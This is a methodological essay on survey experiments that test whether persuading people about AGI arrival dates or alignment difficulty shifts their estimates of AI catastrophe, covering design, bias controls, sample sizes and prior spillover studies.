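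Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Asking people to treat the scenario as a general case did nothing. Adding details about military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences on trade, alliances and closely related features, but not on region, religion or wealth. An AI study could similarly state, in both its early and late texts, that AGI will descend from today's systems. But some details would block the inference under study. If both texts stated that safety laws will be equally strict whatever the date, Ana would have one less reason to think a later date safer.

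The most effective remedy was to give the difference an accidental cause. Participants read about an officer who shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country stayed democratic. Because luck decided the outcome, participants could infer little from the type of government about the country's wealth or religion, and the two groups differed much less on most background features. Ben's routine budget deal works the same way, because it explains why regulation passed without implying that anything alarming had happened.

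For arrival dates, the accident might be an earthquake that either destroys or narrowly misses the factories that make most advanced AI chips. But this would show how people reason about a hypothetical delay, not what happens when their own expectations change. Accidents also have associations that can affect people's answers. A president who survives a shooting may attract sympathy, so Dafoe and colleagues also tested a version in which a dictator's death led to democracy. The effect of the shooting reversed, as expected if people were reacting to the type of government.

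Researchers can check for unwanted inferences with what Dafoe and colleagues call *placebo tests*, which are questions about things the target could not have changed. Their questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier. An AI study could ask how carefully the largest AI companies tested their models in 2025. The arrival of AGI in the 2030s cannot alter what companies did in 2025, so if the early-arrival text makes readers think worse of that testing, it has probably leaked. (They might instead have reasoned that AGI could only come so early if companies had been cutting corners.)

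### Which texts to compare

The study should include texts that argue in both directions. People may become uneasy just from reading about AI, in which case both an early-arrival and a late-arrival text would raise catastrophe estimates relative to the bridge text. If the early text raises them by 4 points and the late text by 2, and the two arguments are equally strong, then about 3 points come from reading about AI and only 1 point in either direction comes from the argument about dates. With only the early text, researchers would have attributed all 4 points to the argument. Comparing the two directions does not rule out a shared disposition, since a reassuring text about dates could make people more cheerful about technology in general.

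Targeting a second crux, such as the difficulty of alignment, helps researchers distinguish the effect of an argument from a general change in mood. A text that persuades Ana to expect an early AGI should make her think governments will have less time to prepare. If another text persuades her that alignment needs five more years of research instead of fifteen, she should lower her estimate of the chance of unintended goals, but she has no reason to change her view of how well governments would handle a power-seeking system. A change in mood would affect much the same beliefs whichever text produced it. Ideally, each crux would have two texts with different arguments, so that the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen sentence.

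*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used a similar set of arms outside AI risk. A language model first asked people about a strongly held attitude and the belief most central to it. Participants then read an argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not brought up, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects lasted at least a week. But arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. This fits with people reasoning from belief to attitude, though an argument may also have influenced the attitude directly.

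An AI study could use this idea by randomly assigning each person an argument about either the crux with their widest conditional gap or a crux with a narrow one. If both arguments moved the catastrophe estimate equally far for each point they moved the targeted belief, inference would be an unlikely explanation.

The unrelated text controls for changes that would have happened anyway. It should be about as long and as difficult as the others, and it should not mention danger. For example, a text about restoring old bridges should not mention a collapse.

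The last arm changes people's mood without giving them evidence about AI. Its text might describe a family who lost their home in a flood. If this text raises catastrophe estimates, researchers can use the anxiety ratings from the pilot to estimate roughly how much of the other spillovers comes from mood. For example, the flood text might raise anxiety by 0.5 standard deviations and catastrophe estimates by 1 point, while the early-arrival text raises anxiety by only 0.1 standard deviations. If the effect of anxiety is proportional, it accounts for about 0.2 points of the early-arrival text's spillover. Reading about a flood probably won't make people gloomier about technology, so this arm cannot rule out that kind of gloom as a cause of the other spillovers.

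### Fixed texts and conversations

Instead of giving people a text, researchers could have them talk to an AI system that argues for the target belief. Conversations are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both on British political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, using models available in May 2025. A 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 3 points more. With GPT-4.5, the text shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation shifted them by 3.6 points more.

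A larger target effect makes spillover easier to detect, but a conversation is much harder to keep to one crux. Participants can ask whether AGI will be safe, and worried people are probably more likely to ask, so what each person reads depends on what they already believed. The most persuasive instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues tried was to provide facts and evidence. The conversations they checked contained about five factual claims each, and any of those claims could bear on another crux. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

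Using a chatbot to argue for early AGI creates another problem, because a fluent argument is itself evidence of what AI can do, and people may find it unsettling that a machine has changed their mind. The control group should therefore talk to the same model for just as long about an unrelated topic, such as bridges. This helps only partly, since a chatbot that wins an argument is more impressive than one that describes bridges.

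Researchers could instruct the model to discuss only dates, and ask raters to mark every reference to another crux in the transcripts. They should keep the conversations that stray in the analysis, because people who steer the discussion towards danger differ from people who don't, and removing them from one group would undo the random assignment. For the main study I would choose a fixed text, since researchers can check every word beforehand. Conversations are worth trying if the fixed texts barely change the target belief.

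### Choosing the questions

Asking for every belief as a probability is simplest and puts them all on the same scale. The question about dates should therefore ask for the chance of AGI by 2035, not the year people expect it.

The exact wording of the questions also affects which spillovers to expect from inference. An early-arrival text should make Ana more worried about unintended goals, but it should not change her estimate of how long alignment research will take. A researcher who asked only about unintended goals, and treated the answers as a measure of how difficult people think alignment is, might wrongly conclude that the text had changed their views on that difficulty. Asking both questions shows whether people change only the answer that depends on the arrival date.

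Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that AI survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, whom they sample and when they ask. They also found that surveys make too little use of validated measures. By reusing established wordings, such as the definition of catastrophe in Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers can at least compare their control group with earlier samples.

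The question about an unrelated danger should specify a nuclear meltdown caused by equipment failure or a natural disaster, because someone who expects advanced AI soon might reasonably worry that hackers will use it to attack nuclear plants.

For each targeted crux, the researchers should also ask directly for both conditional probabilities of catastrophe.

### When to ask them

Asking the conditional questions in a separate survey a week earlier should make them less likely to prompt an inference. But a week may not be enough, since McGuire's students gave more consistent answers a week after first seeing his questions. A random half of participants could answer the conditional questions before the message, and the other half only at the end of the study. If spillover is similar in both halves, asking the questions before the message probably did not cause it.

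Asking for the beliefs themselves beforehand has a clearer benefit, because adjusting for each person's earlier answer removes much of the variation between people. In catastrophe estimates, that variation is far larger than the change any short text is likely to cause. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found in six studies that asking beforehand gave more precise estimates and tended to yield the same results as asking only afterward.

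In a larger test, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic experiments on 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether people answered the outcome question once or twice. Asking twice shrank the estimated effects by about 20% (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%). But it also cut standard errors by 31% to 48% in the experiments where each person saw only one version of the message. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies.

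If asking about beliefs before the message shrinks both effects by 20%, the spillover ratio stays the same. For example, if the target effect falls from 12 points to 9.6 and the spillover from 3 to 2.4, the ratio is still 0.25. But people may defend a catastrophe estimate they have already given more stubbornly than a date they have already given. If only the spillover shrinks, the ratio falls to 0.2. I know of no study that has checked this, so it would be worth asking some participants nothing about AI before the message.

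Researchers often place the two sets of questions far apart so that people forget their first answers. Within a single survey, the distance seems to matter little. In Jordan and colleagues' data, effects were very slightly smaller when the questions were farther apart, the opposite of what the usual advice assumes. They did not test gaps of days or weeks.

Showing each person both the early and the late text, with questions after each, saves money but can give a wrong estimate of the texts' effect. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can happen when the first text still affects people's answers after the second. Suppose people put the chance of AGI by 2035 20 points higher after the early text than after the late one, and whichever text comes first keeps pulling later answers 5 points in its own direction. In the second round, people who have just read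 the early text answer 5 points too low, and people who have just read the late text answer 5 points too high. The difference between them is then only 10 points, and averaging the two rounds gives 15 instead of 20.

Liu and Zhang also show that, under mild conditions, a test for this carryover has less power than the test for the message's own effect, so passing it is only weak evidence that there is no carryover. Carryover is especially likely when the two messages argue in opposite directions. But the first round is still a valid experiment by itself, so a second text does no harm if it comes after all the important questions.

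After the message, half of the participants should give their catastrophe estimate before answering about the cruxes, and half afterwards. Someone who has just written down an earlier arrival date may feel obliged to raise their catastrophe estimate, and asking for the estimate first avoids this. The order may not matter much. Dafoe and colleagues randomized the order of their questions and detected no relevant effects, and *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports a similar result from five surveys with 15,159 participants. But an arrival date and a catastrophe estimate are more closely linked than most pairs of survey questions, so the order could matter more here.

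People may also need time to work out what an earlier date implies, which is a reason to ask them again after a week or more. But the target effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after the conversations with GPT-4o. If a target effect of 12 points faded to 5, people with a conditional gap of 25 points should show a spillover of only 1.25 points. Spillover could therefore shrink even as more people made the inference.

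The ratio is a better guide in this case. A rise from 0.1 on the day to 0.25 two weeks later would suggest that people had made the connection. It could also mean that they had forgotten the argument but were still worried, so the follow-up should repeat the question about an unrelated danger.

### Participants who guess the purpose

*Demand effects* occur when participants work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. They are a concern here because participants who read an argument for early AGI and then answer questions about human extinction could easily guess the study's purpose.

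Most of the evidence from online experiments suggests that people don't change their answers much when they know a study's hypothesis. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, a random portion of whom were told what each experiment was for. This did not change the treatment effects. Offering people money to give the expected answer sometimes did, but not on average. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was testing but not their answers.

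Economists have reached similar conclusions. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that strong pressure on participants, in either direction, eliminated or reversed any of four classic results. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviewed the literature and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

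*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* provides contrary evidence. It combined 52 studies that had manipulated what participants knew about the researchers' expectations. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to one of 0.46 away from it.

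I think demand effects threaten spillover results more than most experimental results, because spillovers are likely to be small. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) induced demand in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they reasonably call modest. But if catastrophe estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations is 3.25 points, slightly more than the whole spillover in the invented early-arrival study. Using texts that argue in both directions does not solve the problem, since someone who reads that AGI is far off can guess that they are expected to be less worried.

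Researchers can use the same technique to measure how much demand affects the answers. They tell one small random group that they expect readers to become more worried, and another that they expect readers to become less worried. If the two groups' estimates differ by less than a point, and the groups are large enough to measure this precisely, demand probably cannot explain a spillover of 3 points. Mixing the AI questions with questions on other subjects also helps by making the study's purpose less obvious.

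### A specimen design

The study takes three weeks. On day 8, each participant reads one of six texts of about 200 words, chosen at random:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Early arrival | AI can finish longer and longer office tasks, so AGI could arrive by 2035 |
| Late arrival | AI still struggles with work that has no checkable answer, so AGI may take until 2060 |
| Alignment is hard | Training rewards what looks right to developers, and fixing this could take decades |
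| Alignment is easier | Researchers can already correct some unintended behaviour, and the rest may take a few years |
| Unrelated | How masons restore old bridges |
| Mood | A family loses its home in a flood |

The belief questions begin with a definition: "Advanced AI means AI that does nearly all office work better than highly skilled professionals." Participants answer the first seven questions with a number from 0% to 100%.

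1. What is the chance that advanced AI will exist by the end of 2035?
2. What is the chance that researchers will need more than ten years from now to learn how to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers want?
3. What is the chance that the first advanced AI will have goals its developers did not intend?
4. If it has such goals, what is the chance that it will try to gain power or avoid being switched off?
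5. If it tries to gain power, what is the chance that governments, companies and the public will fail to stop it?
6. What is the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?
7. What is the chance that equipment failure or a natural disaster will cause a meltdown at a nuclear power plant by 2040?
8. How carefully did the largest AI companies test their models before releasing them in 2025? (Five options, from "not at all" to "very carefully".)

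The conditional questions are "Suppose advanced AI exists by the end of 2035. What is the chance of the outcome in question 6?" and "Suppose it does not exist by then. What is the chance of that outcome?" A second pair has the same form but is about needing more than ten years of alignment research.

| Day | What participants do |
|---|---|
| 1 | A random half answer the belief questions and then the conditional questions. A quarter answer only the belief questions. The last quarter answer questions about other subjects. |
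| 8 | Everyone reads a text and answers the belief questions. Half answer question 6 first, and half answer it after the questions about the cruxes. |
| 22 | Everyone answers the belief questions again. A random half of those who answered the conditional questions on day 1 then see those answers and may revise their catastrophe estimate. Everyone finishes with the conditional questions. |

At the end of day 22, the researchers explain that each text about AI gave only one side and show participants the best arguments for the other side.

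## Estimating spillover and choosing a sample size

Suppose the early-arrival text in the specimen study adds 10 percentage points to people's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2035. If they think, on average, that catastrophe is 20 points more likely with an early arrival than with a late one, Jeffrey's formula predicts that their catastrophe estimates will rise by 2 points. People's catastrophe estimates differ so much that a 2-point rise is hard to detect without a large sample.

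### From two effects to a ratio

To estimate the target effect, the researchers compare the average chance of AGI by 2035 given by people who read the early-arrival text with the average given by people who read about bridges, adjusting for each person's answers on day 1. They estimate the spillover to each non-target belief in the same way, then divide it by the target effect.

Suppose each group has 1,250 people, answers to both questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's day 1 answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones. The text raises people's estimate of the chance of early AGI by 10 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 11.4) and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2 points (0.6 to 3.4), so the spillover ratio is 0.2.

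An interval for the ratio has to account for error in both effects and for both being estimated from the same people. *Bootstrapping* does this. A computer draws 1,250 participants at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculates both effects and their ratio. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Coppock and Green resampled whole respondents this way to get an interval for their ratio. In the invented study, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.34, so a sample large enough to detect the spillover is too small to distinguish a ratio of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Narrowing the interval to between 0.15 and 0.25 would take about 10,000 people per group.

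### When the message barely changes its target

Suppose a weaker text changes the date belief by only 1 point, and the true ratio is still 0.2. Each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.7 points. One study might by chance yield a target effect of 0.2 points and a spillover of 0.9, a ratio of 4.5. The next might yield −0.3 and 0.6, a ratio of −2. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, call this a "divide-by-zero" problem and warn that bootstrapping cannot generally fix it.

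The *Anderson–Rubin interval* avoids the division. To test whether the ratio could be 0.3, researchers subtract 0.3 times each person's answer about dates from that person's catastrophe estimate. If 0.3 is the true ratio, the result should have the same average in both groups, apart from chance. The interval contains every ratio that passes this test. In *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, Angrist and Kolesár (2021) note that a 95% interval of this kind is infinitely long when the target effect is not significant at the 5% level. An infinite interval is appropriate in that case because the message has not detectably changed its target.

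Testing whether the ratio is zero involves no subtraction, so it is the same as testing whether the catastrophe estimate differs between the groups. Researchers can therefore test for spillover without calculating a ratio.

Angrist and Kolesár show that selecting results by the strength of the first effect (here, the text's effect on its target belief) usually increases the bias, so researchers who test several texts should not report ratios only for those that clearly changed their target. They should choose their texts in a pilot with different participants and then report every text they use in the main study.

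### Reading the ratio as the effect of a belief

Economists would call random assignment to the early-arrival text an *instrumental variable* for the date belief if it changes that belief and satisfies the exclusion restriction, meaning that it affects the catastrophe estimate only through that belief. If both conditions hold, the ratio measures how many points the catastrophe estimate changes for each point of change in the date belief. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) sets out when this interpretation is justified.

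The exclusion restriction allows other cruxes to change. If Ana expects AGI sooner, concludes that governments will have less time to prepare, and therefore raises her catastrophe estimate, both later changes are effects of her new belief about the date. The restriction fails if the text gives her some other reason to doubt governments.

Even a small leak matters when the target effect is small, because the ratio divides the leak by the target effect. Suppose the text directly adds 0.5 points to catastrophe estimates. This raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.25 if the target effect is 10 points, but to 0.45 if the target effect is 2 points. Researchers can report how the ratio changes under several assumed leaks. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) offers a formal method that allows for direct effects.

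Comparing the early-arrival text with the late-arrival text rather than the bridge text removes some of these problems. Information about one subject often changes beliefs about another, but Vilfort and Zhang show that this does no harm if it happens equally in both groups.

The early–late comparison also helps when some people change their minds in the wrong direction. Suppose 80% of participants raise their chance of early AGI by 15 points after reading the early text. The other 20% already thought AGI was nearly certain by 2035, find the argument weaker than they expected, and lower their chance by 10 points. The average target effect is 10 points. If the first group has a conditional gap of 10 points and the second a gap of 60, their catastrophe estimates change by +1.5 and −6 points, which average to zero across all participants. The ratio is then zero even though everyone reasoned from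 the date. This cancellation cannot happen in the early–late comparison if everyone would give early AGI a higher chance after the early text than after the late one, and nobody thinks an early arrival is safer.

Even then, the ratio gives more weight to people whose date belief changes more. If those people care least about the date, the ratio understates the average effect. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) reanalysed six published studies with a method that weights everyone equally. The average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in two. His explanation is that people whose decisions depend on a belief have usually researched it already, so new information changes their belief less.

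### Why mediation analysis does not solve the problem

Psychologists often use *mediation analysis* to find out how a treatment works. Here, they would estimate how much the text changes the date belief, then how strongly the date belief predicts catastrophe estimates among people who read the same text. Multiplying the two gives the text's "indirect effect" on catastrophe estimates through the date belief.

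This can produce a spurious effect. Suppose, as in an earlier example of a shared disposition, that the two beliefs have a correlation of 0.28 but neither influences the other. A narrow text raises estimates of the chance of early AGI by 10 points and leaves catastrophe estimates unchanged. Among people who read the same text, those whose early AGI estimates are 10 points higher still have catastrophe estimates 2.8 points higher, because gloomy people give higher numbers for both. The analysis would wrongly find that the text raised catastrophe estimates by 2.8 points by changing beliefs about early AGI and lowered them by 2.8 points through some other route.

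The method works only if date beliefs are as good as random among people who read the same text and have the same measured background. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) call this assumption *sequential ignorability* in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*. Adjusting for day 1 answers would remove some of the influence of a gloomy temperament, but not the influence of a mood that the text itself creates. Imai and colleagues also show that without this assumption, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero when both beliefs are yes-or-no answers. In that case, an experiment that randomizes only the message cannot establish even the direction of the indirect effect.

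They propose adding a second experiment that also randomly encourages people to change the intermediate belief. For AI risk, the encouragement could be a different argument about dates. If an argument about office tasks and one about computing power give the same ratio of spillover to target effect, leakage becomes a less likely explanation, since each argument's leakage would have to be proportional to its effect on the target belief. Green, Ha and Bullock (2010), in *Enough Already about “Black Box” Experiments*, argue that even sophisticated experiments need strong assumptions to show how an effect comes about, and that researchers need an extensive programme of experiments instead of a single study.

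### How many people to recruit

The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of finding an effect of the expected size at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations. A 2-point spillover is 2/25, or 0.08 standard deviations, so each group needs about 2,450 people. Adjusting for an earlier answer multiplies this number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51 and each group needs about 1,250.

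| Target effect | Conditional gap | Spillover | People per group | With earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 points | 1 point | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 10 points | 20 points | 2 points | 2,450 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 30 points | 3 points | 1,090 | 560 |
| 20 points | 20 points | 4 points | 610 | 310 |

Doubling the effect on the target belief cuts the required sample to a quarter, so a more persuasive text can save a lot of money. Comparing the early and late texts with each other can also double the effect. If each text moves the date belief by 10 points, in opposite directions, their readers will differ by 20 points on that belief and 4 points on the catastrophe estimate.

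The reduction in sample size from using earlier answers is less certain. Jordan and colleagues found that asking a question twice slightly weakens effects. If a 2-point spillover shrank by 20%, to 1.6 points, each group would need about 1,950 people instead of 1,250. If it shrank by 30%, each group would need about 2,550, which would eliminate the reduction. A week's gap may also weaken the correlation between earlier and later answers. If that correlation is 0.5, each group needs about 1,840 people even if the spillover doesn't shrink.

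In the specimen study, only three quarters of participants answer the belief questions on day 1. Ignoring shrinkage, the study needs about 1,430 people per text, or 8,600 across all six texts, to detect a 2-point spillover relative to the bridge text. If 15% of recruits drop out before day 8, the researchers must recruit about 10,000. Those dropouts should not bias the comparison between texts, because they leave before the researchers assign anyone a text.

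### Comparing people with their own predictions

The average spillover could come from reasoning or from mood. To separate them, researchers could multiply each person's change in the date belief by their conditional gap, then compare the product with the change in their catastrophe estimate. But answers also change for reasons unrelated to the text. Someone who saw alarming news during the week might raise both answers and so appear to have inferred one from the other.

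A safer method is to sort people by the gap they stated on day 1, and then compare readers of the early text with readers of the bridge text among people with similar gaps. The results might look like this if a third of participants have each gap (the numbers are invented):

| Stated gap | Target effect | Spillover from inference | Spillover from mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 points | 0 points | 1.7 points |
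| 20 points | 10 points | 2 points | 1.7 points |
| 40 points | 8 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |

The average spillover is 1.7 points in both cases. The first row is especially useful because people who think the date makes no difference have nothing to infer from it. If their catastrophe estimates rise, the text has probably conveyed something besides the date or changed their mood. A regression can let the text's effect vary smoothly with the gap. It should also let the effect vary with the starting catastrophe estimate, which tends to be higher among people with wide gaps.

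Measurement error can make the effect of reasoning look like an effect of mood. Suppose people's true gaps average 20 points, with a standard deviation of 15, and each of their two conditional answers contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The stated gap is the difference between the two answers, so it contains both errors. Only 53% of the variance in stated gaps then comes from differences in true gaps. This share is called the *reliability*.

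Suppose everyone follows Jeffrey's formula and the text raises everyone's chance of early AGI by 10 points. Each extra point of true gap then adds 0.1 points of spillover, but each extra point of *stated* gap adds only 0.053. People who stated a gap of zero would still raise their catastrophe estimates by about 0.9 points, because many of them do think the date matters. An analyst might wrongly attribute those 0.9 points, nearly half of the 2-point spillover, to mood.

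Researchers can correct for this using the control group, because some of its members answer the conditional questions on both day 1 and day 22. If their true gaps stay the same and their errors on the two days are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their two stated gaps equals the reliability. Dividing the estimate of 0.053 by the reliability of 0.53 recovers the true value of 0.1. Angrist and Kolesár cite reliabilities of about 0.9 for years of schooling and 0.65 to 0.75 for hourly wages. People's answers about hypothetical catastrophes are probably less reliable than either.

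Detecting this pattern takes more people than detecting the average spillover. With a reliability of 0.53 and earlier answers from everyone, comparing the early text with the bridge text would take about 4,200 people per text, while comparing the early text with the late text would take about 1,050. Only half of the specimen study's participants answer the conditional questions on day 1, so its early and late texts would need about 2,100 readers each.

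### Many outcomes, and none

Each of the four argument texts has seven non-target questions, which makes 28 tests. If the texts had no spillover and the tests were independent, there would still be a 76% chance that at least one result was significant at the 5% level. The researchers should therefore name one main test in advance, such as a comparison of catastrophe estimates after the early text with those after the late text.

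For the rest, they can use the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. They find the largest *p*-value that is below its threshold, and count it and every smaller one as significant. Coppock and Green estimated 144 effects on non-target attitudes. Nine were significant before this correction, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none were significant afterwards.

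The correction is less suitable for the questions about nuclear meltdowns and safety testing in 2025, because a stricter threshold makes a leaky text easier to miss. The researchers should also report those results without the correction.

A result that is not significant could mean that there is no spillover or that the study had too little data. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these possibilities. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest spillover they would care about. If the early–late comparison should produce 4 points, they might choose 2, which is half the prediction. They conclude that any spillover is smaller than this if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. (A 90% interval is equivalent to testing each limit separately at the 5% level.)

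Suppose two studies both estimate a spillover of 0.5 points. The first has a standard error of 0.6, so its interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and excludes a spillover of 2 points. The second has a standard error of 2, so its interval runs from −2.8 to 3.8 and is compatible with both no spillover and nearly all of the predicted amount.

If the true spillover is zero, a study that has everyone's earlier answers needs about 1,370 people per text for an 80% chance of ruling out a spillover of 2 points or more in either direction. Ruling out 1 point or more takes about 5,460 people per text. A text that persuaded nobody would also show no spillover, so the researchers should first check that the text changed the belief it targeted.

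### Percentage points or log-odds

A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles someone's estimate of the danger but barely changes an average measured in percentage points. Researchers who study small probabilities therefore often use *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in which a doubling from 0.1% is about as large a change as a doubling from 1%.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds can reverse a comparison. When the Forecasting Research Institute's two illustrative participants raise the probability of their own crux from 20% to 40%, the concerned participant should lower their catastrophe estimate by 4.7 points and the skeptic should raise theirs by 0.6. But the skeptic's change is larger in log-odds, at 0.47 compared with 0.27. The skeptic's spillover ratio is 0.03 in percentage points and 0.48 in log-odds. The researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

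Percentage points are the better choice for the main test. Jeffrey's formula is an equation about probabilities, and the conditional gap predicts the spillover ratio only on that scale. Log-odds also give great weight to tiny differences that few people can judge. Going from 0.0001% to 0.001% counts as much as going from 10% to 53%. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the researchers would have to replace it with a small number, and their choice could affect the result.

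Log-odds are still useful as a second analysis, especially with expert forecasters, who often give estimates well below 1%. Log-odds also help when a gloomy text multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The effect of such a text can look like inference in percentage points, but in log-odds it is the same for everyone. To test inference in log-odds, researchers should use Jeffrey's formula to predict each person's new probability, then convert both the prediction and the person's actual answer to log-odds.

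## How much spillover experiments on other subjects have found

The sample a study needs depends on how much spillover the researchers expect. Experiments that changed one belief about politics or conspiracy theories and then measured others give some idea. In several, the other beliefs hardly moved. In one, they moved more than a quarter as far as the target belief, and much of the change remained two months later. None of the researchers appears to have asked participants for conditional probabilities, so when spillover is small, we can't tell whether people missed a connection between two beliefs or thought there was none.

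### Op-eds about wasteful government

For their main experiment, Coppock and Green used four op-eds from the American press. One argued that users rather than taxpayers should pay for transport, one supported a flat tax, one opposed government health care for veterans, and one opposed bank regulation. All four complained about government waste or meddling, so a reader convinced by one had some reason to trust government less in the other three areas.

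Participants read one op-ed or were in a control group, then answered four questions on each of the four subjects. Coppock and Green ran the experiment on workers from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), people from the survey marketplace Lucid, and a group they call elites. The elites were congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people who worked in finance, and 97% of them read the news at least daily. Effects in the table are in standard deviations.

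| Sample | People | Average correlation between subjects | Target effect | Spillover | Spillover ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Elites | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 (−0.26 to 0.26) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.05) |

The op-eds clearly changed readers' minds about the subjects they covered, with 39 of 48 target effects significant. Views on the other subjects barely moved, and none of the 144 spillover estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. Coppock and Green asked readers again ten days and a month later, which gave them time to think through what they had read. The target effects had faded somewhat but remained significant after a month, and there was still no sign of spillover.

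The article gives the pooled spillover ratio for the three samples as 1.4%. Errata on Coppock's website correct this to −1.7%, with the same 95% interval of −8% to 6%. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the correction doesn't affect the conclusion.

The pooled figure is weak evidence about elites, though, because they contribute only about 7% of it, judging by the widths of the three intervals. The rest comes from two samples of ordinary Americans, whose views on the four subjects were almost uncorrelated to begin with. Spillover is still possible in that case, as Coppock and Green point out. An op-ed that made everyone equally more sceptical of two programmes would shift views of both and leave them uncorrelated. But the puzzle about AI risk is why correlated beliefs are correlated, and only the elites had much of a correlation to explain. Their correlation was 0.22, about as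 strong as the one between AGI dates and catastrophe estimates among AI safety leaders.

Elites are also the closest of the three groups to AI experts. Their interval extends to 0.26, so it includes 0.2, the ratio expected from inference when people think catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely if the crux is true. With the same op-eds and questions, researchers would need around 15,000 elites, nearly seven times as many, to narrow the interval to about 0.1 on either side.

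The op-ed results also call for caution because evidence that the government runs veterans' hospitals badly is only weak evidence about the best way to tax income. Coppock and Green found almost no spillover, which is what we would expect from inference if readers thought the subjects had little to do with each other.

### Beliefs with a closer connection

Coppock and Green's second study covered subjects that seem more closely related. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points when they repeated the study with 2,954 people. Everyone then answered four more questions, one about officials who object to same-sex marriage, one about a constitutional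 ban on same-sex marriage, and two about prayer in schools. Answers to all five questions were fairly strongly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.7), but the wording did not detectably raise support for the religious or traditional side on any of the other four.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions and the wording may not have changed anyone's beliefs. A person can think throughout the survey that religious employers deserve an exemption and that other employers do not. That person has learned nothing that would affect their view of school prayer. An experiment on AI risk would make the same mistake if it asked one group about "AGI" and the other about "AGI built by a reckless company", then treated the difference between their answers as a change of mind.

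The third study is a much better test. It repeats an experiment by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people one of two graphs of the same data on American income inequality. On one, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100 and the rise in inequality looked slight, while on the other the axis covered only the range of the data and the rise looked dramatic. More people believed that inequality had risen after seeing the second graph, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in Coppock and Green's repeat. Because the graphs differed only in scale, neither gave readers a separate argument about whether the economy was fair.

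People who saw the steeper graph rated the economic system as slightly less fair, by 0.18 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.07 in the repeat. Neither effect was significant, and Coppock and Green concluded that few people adjust one of these beliefs to fit the other. They did not combine the two samples, but a standard weighted average of the effects is 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.21. The effect on beliefs about inequality was about half a standard deviation, so the spillover ratio is about 0.2, with a plausible range from zero to 0.4.

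In the one study where the first belief is an obvious reason for the second, the best estimate of the spillover ratio is the same as in the invented study of AGI dates, but the data are also compatible with no spillover. Coppock and Green's three studies show that persuasion does not automatically spread across someone's political views. They leave open whether persuading someone of a reason also persuades them of the conclusion it supports.

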